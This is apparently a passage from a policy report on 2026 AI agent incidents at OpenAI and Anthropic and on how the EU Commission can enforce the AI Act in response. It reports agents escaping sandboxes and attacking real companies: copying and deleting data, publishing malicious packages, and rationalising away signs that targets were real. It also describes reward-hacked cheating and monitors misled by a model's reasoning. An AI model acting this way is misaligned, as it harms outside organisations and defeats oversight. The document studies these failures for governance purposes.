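No outside party has yet confirmed that these measures will work. METR has argued that investigators should examine whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes, as The Decoder reports, and thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The August investigation did not cover this question. OpenAI identified habits that training had rewarded, including cheating and improvised communication, which a stronger sandbox does not remove.

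### What OpenAI decided about Sol afterwards

OpenAI published a new assessment of Sol on 6 August, 16 days after disclosing the break-in. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an updated version of Sol for ChatGPT, which the company again rated High and below Critical for cyber risk. The company kept the same safeguards and gave more people access to its newer models.

The card reports new test results from simulated company networks. The updated Sol passed 10 of 12 scenarios. A scenario counted as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Sol failed to get past a firewall or forge a trusted certificate.

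But OpenAI's main reason for keeping the new version below Critical was that its measured abilities were similar to those of the July version, which had also been rated below Critical. This reasoning works only if the July rating was sound, and the incident had put that in doubt.

OpenAI stated that the August update did not replace the July models. Customers of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, continued to use the July release of Sol. In both products, a model carries out long tasks with tools, which is closer to the conditions of the incident than ordinary conversation is.

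On 28 July, OpenAI promised to take the matter to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework once it completed its review. In the technical report, it says the investigation and fixes went through its established safety governance, but it gives no new conclusion on whether Sol's risks are acceptable. OpenAI may have given one to the AI Office, which has asked the company about its agent incidents. As of early October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have taken the break-in into account in any published decision on the July version.

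### Pauses, restarts and a shelved release

OpenAI's most costly decisions concerned models that customers could not yet use:

| Decision in 2026 | Did it restrict a model on sale? | Did it include a new public decision on Sol? |
|---|---|---|
| August: two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release | No | No |
| 28 August: restart of the largest planned training run | No | No |
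| September: release of GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber access | It limited Astra, not Sol | It concerned Astra |
| September: pause in training, tests and tool use for the most capable models | Unclear, but reports describe a pause in training | None reported |
| September: cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release | No | None reported |
| Proposal to require safety cases for training | No | No |

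Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, and OpenAI had found that it sometimes rewarded cheating. Pausing this training therefore addressed a likely cause of the incident. On 26 August, the largest run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller ones to study the models' behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. These are reasonable conditions for restarting, but OpenAI did not publish what results would count as passing. It restarted the run two days later, and outsiders cannot tell how strong the new evidence was.

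The Code applies to development as well as sale, so a company may also have to find the risk acceptable before it resumes training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a September post on its next flagship model, describes the pause and the restart. In the post, OpenAI also classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

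That decision may have drawn on lessons from July. One of the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, though with different later training. But stricter conditions for Astra do not show that the conditions for Sol were adequate. The new monitoring rules require OpenAI to monitor models at Sol's level only during training and tests, but to monitor Astra-class models whenever they use tools as well.

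The September pause followed another escape. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got around an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the wording could cover customers' use, but the press understood it as a pause in training. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI will resume training only once it is confident it has additional safeguards.

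If OpenAI resumed training in August because it believed its new network controls would contain the agents, the escape shows that belief was wrong for at least one run. The monitoring may have worked better, since OpenAI noticed the problem and stopped the run.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Measure 4.2 requires a provider to keep a model off the market when it cannot find the model's risk acceptable. The test results may also be a reason to reassess GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, if the two models have materially similar abilities and tendencies. OpenAI would then need to show what makes GPT-6 Astra more reliable, or which safeguards make up for the same weakness.

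OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases for training could make later decisions easier to check. Before a training run, a company would have to explain why it expected the sandbox to contain the model and how quickly it would notice an escape. An incident could then show that a written claim was wrong. The requirement would come too late for Sol unless OpenAI also wrote a safety case for the models it already sells.

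## Anthropic's models and three outside organisations, 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its own models had reached the internet during hacking tests. On 30 July 2026, it announced that three of them had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. It mainly blamed the test setup, but in September it withdrew much of that explanation. The cause matters because Anthropic's reasons for selling the models might still hold if the test setup was at fault, but are in doubt if the models were more prone to do harm than it had assumed.

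### Four breaches in seven runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and found the three breaches the next day, in six of the runs. Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Neither company knew that the machines were online.

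Anthropic found a fourth breach in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. Its July search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Infosecurity Magazine dates the breach's disclosure to 9 September.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January) | Took control of an outsider's machine, collected passwords and read one person's data | Almost always assumed the machine was part of the exercise |
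| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Explained them away |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

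The models used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 breach the most damaging because the model gained access to several hundred rows of a working company's data. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

After finding the fourth breach, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four breaches and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but the search can be checked only against those four known breaches.

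If these were serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code, Anthropic's first report to the AI Office was due by 29 July, five days after it identified them. Anthropic's 30 July post does not mention a report. The AI Office has since asked Anthropic questions.

### What Anthropic had decided about misalignment

Anthropic's Model Reports are not public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to meet both the Code and California's law. The published ratings of alignment risk come from a separate policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but they are the best available evidence of what Anthropic believed about the risk of losing control of its models.

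In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". Nobody had yet noticed the January breach. METR (2026) reviewed the report and broadly agreed with it, but noted that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour and suspected that it had missed more.

By April, Anthropic had seen its models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. It judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm, and relied on monitoring, alignment tests and security controls to limit that risk. Anthropic had therefore foreseen the kind of behaviour behind the breaches, but probably not how serious it could become.

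All four breaches happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Anthropic therefore probably already had the evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. It did not read the transcripts until July. It could argue that it had no grounds to update its Model Reports before then, but that would not explain why it did not read them before deciding to release the models.

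### The argument from operational failure

In July, Anthropic argued that the breaches were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Hacking tests instruct a model to attack. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, and the prompt set no limits on where it could search. Test designers also deliberately make fictional targets realistic, so a target's realism is not clear evidence that it is real. If a film director tells a locksmith that every house on a street is part of the set and asks him to open one, the director bears most of the blame for the break-in.

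The comparison with OpenAI also favours Anthropic. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment, whereas Claude used a connection that someone had left open. Each Claude model worked alone, kept to its task and did not hide what it was doing. The newest of the three models in the July disclosure stopped by itself after it identified its target as real. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its products would have blocked the attacks.

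Breaches were also rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But in many of those runs the model may never have encountered a real system, so this rate does not measure how often a model attacks one when it has the chance.

If this account is right, Anthropic mainly needed to close the connection and check its other test environments. Its reasons for selling the models with safeguards could remain valid.

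### Containment, contractors and staff

An operational failure can still invalidate part of an acceptance determination. Anthropic, like OpenAI, ran its tests without the customer safeguards. The risk of this internal use was therefore acceptable only if the test environment kept the models away from real systems, which it failed to do.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. A single layer leaves little safety margin, especially if a contractor maintains it and neither company checks it.

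Anthropic also relied on people and software to notice when something went wrong. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. In training, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that the earliest breach then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The objection became stronger in September, when Anthropic disclosed the January breach, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

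Contractors were also a weak point in a case unrelated to the breaches. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The case shows how a safeguard can work for customers but leave out other people who use the model. A Model Report that cites such a filter should state whose conversations it covers.

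These failures mainly undermine Anthropic's reasons for using the models itself. They may also affect its reasons for selling the models, depending on what the breaches revealed about the models' behaviour.

### What the models did once they were online

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test. According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident did not result from a connection left open by mistake.

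By the end of August, Anthropic had described its own breaches as an operational failure combined with two alignment problems. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by accepting possible harm for the sake of a narrow task.

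Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 are the best evidence for this. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of each step in the run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence this way in only three cases, or about 1%. The model could recognise the signs but rarely did so while pursuing its task.

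Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the malicious package. In some replays, it added stronger signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays with or without them. This suggests that a false belief was not the only cause of the attacks, since weakening the belief did not reduce them.

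Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet changed its behaviour. In replays where Anthropic inserted a line saying so, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

The results for Opus 4.7 fit the operational explanation better. It treated the company as real and the attack as permitted. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added evidence that the company had existed for years. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved harmless reading. A direct message from the operator cut the rate to zero. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might well have prevented this breach.

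The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it seemed in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped again in only about 5% of replays. Anthropic acknowledged that the original outcome may have been lucky.

These experiments are limited because Anthropic edited the transcripts and used language models to grade most of the results. The replayed models may also have continued misbehaviour they saw earlier in the transcript. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between versions of the same replay than in any single rate. The finding that Mythos 5 carried on despite stronger evidence comes from such a comparison.

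### Whether customers face the same risk

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It tested the filters that block cyberattacks for users of Fable 5, its most capable generally available model in July 2026, and found that they would have stopped all three breaches disclosed that month almost immediately. This is a strong reason to think most customers were safe from similar attacks.

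In June, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has extra safeguards for general use, and as Mythos 5, which is for a small group of trusted partners. The Code treats the two as one model, as it does the versions of OpenAI's Sol, so the Mythos 5 breach also counts as an incident involving Fable 5. But the partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber filters, so Anthropic cannot rely on those filters to justify their access.

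The behaviour also occurs outside hacking tasks. Anthropic gave its models simulated software and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a closed environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Customers may rarely set tasks like these, but people do give coding agents tasks that the agents cannot complete within their permissions.

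Anthropic's other safeguards gave mixed results. A filter in Claude Code that checks each action before it happens would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run, but only 7% in the research model's run. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. Claude's claim in that reasoning that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too.

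This finding is undercutting evidence in the sense described earlier. If a model's reasoning can lead a monitor to classify an attack as harmless, a long period without alerts is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong. The finding casts doubt on any assessment that relied on similar monitoring, including assessments of models not involved in the breaches.

Anthropic also traced part of the problem to a choice it made before release. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. Measure 7.2 requires a provider to describe how it decided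 to proceed, so this choice belongs in an updated Model Report.

On the evidence published by September, Anthropic had reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had been materially undermined, at least for loss of control. It wrote that the incidents had "changed our view of how severe the consequences" of known alignment problems could be. It also admitted that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment this serious. The case for reassessing Opus 4.7 is weaker because the model responded well to clear limits, but it still attacked a company it had identified as real.

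Anthropic's best remaining defence is that hacking a few companies is very different from a catastrophic loss of control. None of the models pursued a goal of its own. The risk may still have been acceptable, but Anthropic would have to show that in a full reassessment.

### From "very low" to "low"

The Opus 5 card is dated 24 July, the day Anthropic identified the first three breaches. The card rates alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". Its section on that risk does not mention the breaches.

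Anthropic raised the rating three weeks later, in a Risk Report published on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the rating went from "very low" to "low" and that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents (presumably including its own). Axios adds that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

The two ratings are not directly comparable, because a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models at the time, while a system card explains how a new model changes the overall risk assessment. Anthropic has also used the rating terms loosely. The summary of its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that its assessment "remains that risk is low", but according to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had rated Fable 5's risk "very low". The August change is still significant because Anthropic presented it as an increase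 and gave incidents as a reason.

The higher rating of "low" is not a new acceptance determination, because it does not by itself show that the risk meets the company's criteria with a sufficient safety margin. According to The Next Web, the report covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic published it almost four weeks before disclosing the fourth breach and the full results of its experiments, so the rating may have been out of date by 9 September.

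The breaches also weaken the reasoning behind the Opus 5 rating. One of Anthropic's main grounds for the rating was that Opus 5 appeared no more misaligned than Fable 5. That comparison is useful only if Fable 5 was safe enough, and Anthropic later found that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, was unusually prone to this kind of misbehaviour.

Later tests suggest that Opus 5 behaves better than Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the faulty hacking test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated. Another AI model was trying to provoke them, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. These results could support a new justification for Opus 5, but they were not part of the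 24 July decision.

### What stopped and what has resumed

Anthropic's restrictions applied to testing and training. The table shows the position that Anthropic described on 31 August.

| Activity | After the breaches | By 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Paused | Resumed under new rules |
| Anthropic's own cyber tests | Paused briefly | Resumed with software that blocks escape attempts as they happen |
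| Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Paused for several weeks | Most training resumed, but some environments remained paused for manual review or a better monitor |

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, so it was not a response to the breaches. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

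Outside testers must now verify before each evaluation that the environment is closed, and have the model look for ways out under close supervision. They must also confirm that the task can be solved. That check could have helped with the January breach, which began after the model accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it.

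Under the new rules, testers should also tell the model not to access the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. This removes the false statement that much of Anthropic's July argument relied on, but an instruction at the start may not be enough for a long run, and the original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three of the model's own turns before the step, the model stopped in only 40%. The monitoring therefore has to work even when the model ignores its instructions.

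METR is to investigate all four breaches independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Its first agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. If the work began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, that period ends in early November. Anthropic has promised to say more about its security work in its next Risk Report. That report would be an obvious place to explain whether it still accepts the risks of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and why.

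## What the Commission can ask for and order

The public cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic has decided again that the risks of its models are acceptable, but the Commission can ask. By early December 2026, it had sent both companies two rounds of questions and had announced no evaluation, order or fine over the incidents. The Act lets the Commission demand information and take a model off the market, but no article expressly lets it order a provider to make a new acceptance determination.

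### The requests of August and November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their summer incidents before making them public. The Indian Express reports that Commission officials disclosed this on 31 July and said they would see whether to "follow up more formally". Until then, the AI Office had relied on technical compliance dialogues with providers, which the Commission calls a "first tool of choice".

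The office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it used them that month to send its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had both reported the requests by 26 August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, which is probably when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, publicised them, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post of hers from that weekend.

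The Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to leading developers and covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models on the market. The other, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. An acceptance determination may well rest on independent tests and monitoring, but the public descriptions of the requests don't suggest that the Commission asked about the determinations themselves in August.

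The Commission did not name the companies at first. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

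On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions only to these two companies. Three days later, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received all the replies to the first round and was still analysing them. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, she wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some of them from the press.

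A Commission spokesperson later gave a fuller list, which includes how the providers have changed their risk assessment in response to the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the list from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. To answer this item fully, a company has to explain which parts of its assessment changed, and listing new filters would not be enough. It would be hard to give that explanation without revealing whether the company's earlier reasons had failed.

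Going by the reported wording, a company could still evade the question by describing better test methods and stricter rules for future models without mentioning any model already on sale. OpenAI, for instance, could explain its new monitoring without saying whether the July version of Sol still meets its acceptance criteria. The AI Office would learn more by asking for the latest acceptance determination on each model involved, with its date and the evidence available at the time.

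Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. No investigation had become public by early December. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that ministers were calling for a global agreement on AI safety on 1 December, and mentions no action against either company. The AI Office could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, though an order to withdraw a popular model would hardly stay secret.

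### What each power allows

The Commission exercises the following powers mostly through the AI Office.

| Article | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a formal alert | The panel suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and other information | It needs them to assess whether the provider complies with the Act |
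| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission can request compliance measures, mitigations, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate, and mitigations require an evaluation first |
| 101 | The Commission can fine the provider | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

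A request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can use it to obtain the record of a decision not to reassess, which the provider otherwise keeps in its own files, but not an assessment that the provider never made. If the hypothetical provider answers with a dated note reading "no reassessment needed", the AI Office learns something important about how the company handled the decision, but very little about the risk.

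**Evaluations.** The Commission can then test the model. The detailed rules are in an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, including every level of access the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would make it harder for the provider to prepare its model for the tests.

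This access would let the AI Office examine claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the public to take on trust. It could test Sol with the simple software that an outside developer might use, or test how well Anthropic's monitors work when a model's reasoning misdescribes what it is doing. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report from the technology site Heise, the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with both companies about them.

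Finding independent experts may be harder, because the organisations with the most experience of testing these models often gained it by working with the developers. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider or another provider in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. METR agreed in September to investigate Anthropic's breaches, so it might not count as independent for an official evaluation of Claude.

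**Expert alerts.** An alert from the scientific panel gives the AI Office a specific reason to investigate a systemic risk, but the office can investigate without one. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and how well people can monitor models. No public alert appears to have followed. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the experts were concerned about weak safety practices at leading developers and incidents that may go unreported.

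The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years to impose a fine, and if the breach is continuing, the five years begin when the breach ends. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account the commitments the provider made under the Code.

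### The missing reference to Article 55

Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request "appropriate measures to comply" with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act, which cover documentation and copyright, and the EU representatives of foreign providers, respectively. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which shows the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus, still omits Article 55.

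The omission may be deliberate. Article 93(1)(b) deals separately with systemic risk and sets a higher threshold. The Commission may request mitigation measures only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Legislators may have wanted the Commission to examine a model before asking its developer to reduce the risk.

But Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Point (a) does not cover a provider's failure to file a report, and point (b) is about mitigating risk. The Commission could fine the provider or demand the information under Article 91, but it has no express power to order the provider to comply. The Commission can order a provider to correct its copyright policy more directly than it can order one to correct its assessment of biological risks, which is hard to explain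 as a deliberate choice.

A recital of the Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), suggests a wider power. It states that compliance with providers' obligations should be enforceable through "requests to take appropriate measures", and it does not exclude Article 55. A recital can help interpret an unclear provision, but it cannot add an article to a clear list. A provider asked under point (a) to comply with Article 55 would therefore have a good argument that the Commission lacked the power to make the request.

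The gap is smaller in practice than on paper, because Article 101 allows fines for breaches of the Act generally, including Article 55. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93(1)(c), which does not expressly require an evaluation first. It would still have to show that the measure was necessary and appropriate, which would be difficult without testing the model.

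### Whether the Commission can order a new acceptance decision

The Commission enforces the Act, but the acceptance determination comes from the Code. The Commission would therefore need a basis in Article 93 of the Act to directly order a provider to repeat the determination. The closest candidate is its power to request mitigation measures.

The Commission could argue, but only weakly, that a reassessment is a mitigation because it is a governance measure and governance measures can be mitigations. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, so the Act treats these as different activities, and Article 93(1)(b) mentions only mitigation. Deciding again that a risk is acceptable also does not by itself lower it.

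There are better indirect routes. Suppose the hypothetical provider learns that criminals evaded its monitoring, adds a filter and refuses to reassess. The AI Office obtains its records, finds them inadequate and evaluates the model. The office's testers get past the filter, and the model takes over 16 simulated networks, where the provider had reported 9. The Commission could now do any of the following:

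- request a stronger filter under Article 93(1)(b);
- restrict sales to vetted security firms under Article 93(1)(c) until the provider shows that wider sales are safe;
- accept an offer from the provider to add mitigations, test them and report the results, and make that offer binding under Article 93(3).

The restriction comes closest to ordering the provider to decide again. The provider could accept it and sell to fewer customers, but to sell to the others again, it would have to write the justification it had refused to write. The Commission should state what evidence would end the restriction. Otherwise, the provider might submit one report after another without knowing what was missing.

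A result of 16 networks in the evaluation would also require a Signatory to carry out a full reassessment under Measure 7.6, even if the Commission had asked only for a better filter. A Signatory that refused could no longer rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

The Commission could also fine a provider for failing to assess its risks. This is straightforward if the provider did nothing after a serious incident, but much harder if it carried out a short, documented review and concluded that its reasons for accepting the risk still held. Departing from the Code does not by itself breach the Act, so the Commission would have to show that the review was too weak to count as an assessment under Article 55.

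The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests any measure. Commitments can become binding under Article 93(3) only if the provider offers them during such a dialogue. They suit cases in which the provider accepts that something went wrong. A provider that disputes the whole basis of the investigation, as one could over an incident during testing, has less reason to offer commitments.

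In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm to health, safety or other public interests, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures even before it opens proceedings. The Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the rules. A provider might challenge this power in court, arguing that a power to block sales goes beyond the regulation's stated subject of "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards".

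Virkkunen seems to favour a stricter rule than the law contains. cash.ch quotes her as saying in October that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code allows the company to release such a system if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, and OpenAI released Sol on that basis.

The Commission can reopen proceedings that it closed without a fine if the provider breaks its binding commitments, if the decision to close them was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks at EU level change considerably. These grounds are similar to those that require a provider to revisit its own decision to accept systemic risk.

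### The dispute over incidents during testing

Whether the Act covers the incidents is contested. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought the dispute to public attention, and Bot Mutiny gives the main arguments. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

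An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the July break-in would qualify. This approach probably explains why the Commission asked in November which incidents had affected Europe.

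The comparison is stronger as a policy argument than as a legal one. Tests are presumably exempt because they do not endanger outsiders, which is no longer true once an agent is on someone else's servers. Article 2(8) also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. But the Act defines such testing as a developer gathering data on how a system performs in its intended use, which hardly describes an accidental escape. And if enforcement depends on an effect in the EU, the Act would not cover the same containment failure when the victims were in Australia.

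Scannell's argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which was never for sale. It is weaker for Sol, which was already on sale, and for the tested models that Anthropic went on to sell.

For those models, the Commission may not need to win this dispute. It can ask whether the provider's reasons for selling a model today still hold, given everything the provider now knows. The Commission can then use what happened in a test as evidence about a product on the market, without treating the test itself as a breach.

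This approach also avoids a problem with dates. OpenAI could object to a fine for its conduct in July because Article 101 did not apply until 2 August. But if it failed to reassess Sol when it should have, that failure continued after Article 101 began to apply.

### Self-assessment and verification

In November 2026, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) sent an open letter to the European Council, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. As Uuk summarises it, they object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies claim, for example about computing power and test results. They also ask the Commission to follow up its information requests with every other power it has, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

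The objection concerns the core of the acceptance determination, because the provider judges its model by its own criteria and, after an incident, reviews its own judgement.

There are still good reasons to leave this work with the provider. It knows its model best, holds the logs, and can act within hours. If the AI Office had to approve each decision, companies would wait for approval before changing anything, and after an accident they could blame the office that had approved the model. Under such a system, officials would also be setting fixed limits for risks that nobody yet measures well. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want industry-led safety standards.

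The AI Office is too small to take over the job in any case, because its 40 or so safety specialists could not repeat every provider's tests. In June 2026, it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Another 38 people were to join to monitor companies, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, though it co-wrote the open letter and is not a neutral judge of the office's needs.

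Nor does the Code rely on the provider's word alone, since a full reassessment normally involves independent evaluators.

The incidents of 2026 weaken the argument that the provider knows best. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January breach, and outside researchers reported the German wiki incident before OpenAI said anything about it. A company that has overlooked such events may make an honest but wrong declaration, and the threat of a fine for misleading answers will not correct it.

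So the case for verification is strong, but verification would answer only part of the objection. The AI Office could rerun the hypothetical provider's test and confirm that the model takes over 9 simulated networks. The result would not show whether the provider's limit of 20 is sensible. The office can influence such limits only through its guidance on the Code, as it did with the marginal-risk clauses, or by restricting a model whose provider has set them too high.

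The AI Office could begin with fewer than 160 people by checking one published claim on which a provider's decision depends. OpenAI's claim that its product software can cut attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold would be a good choice, because outsiders cannot check it without the original attack rate.
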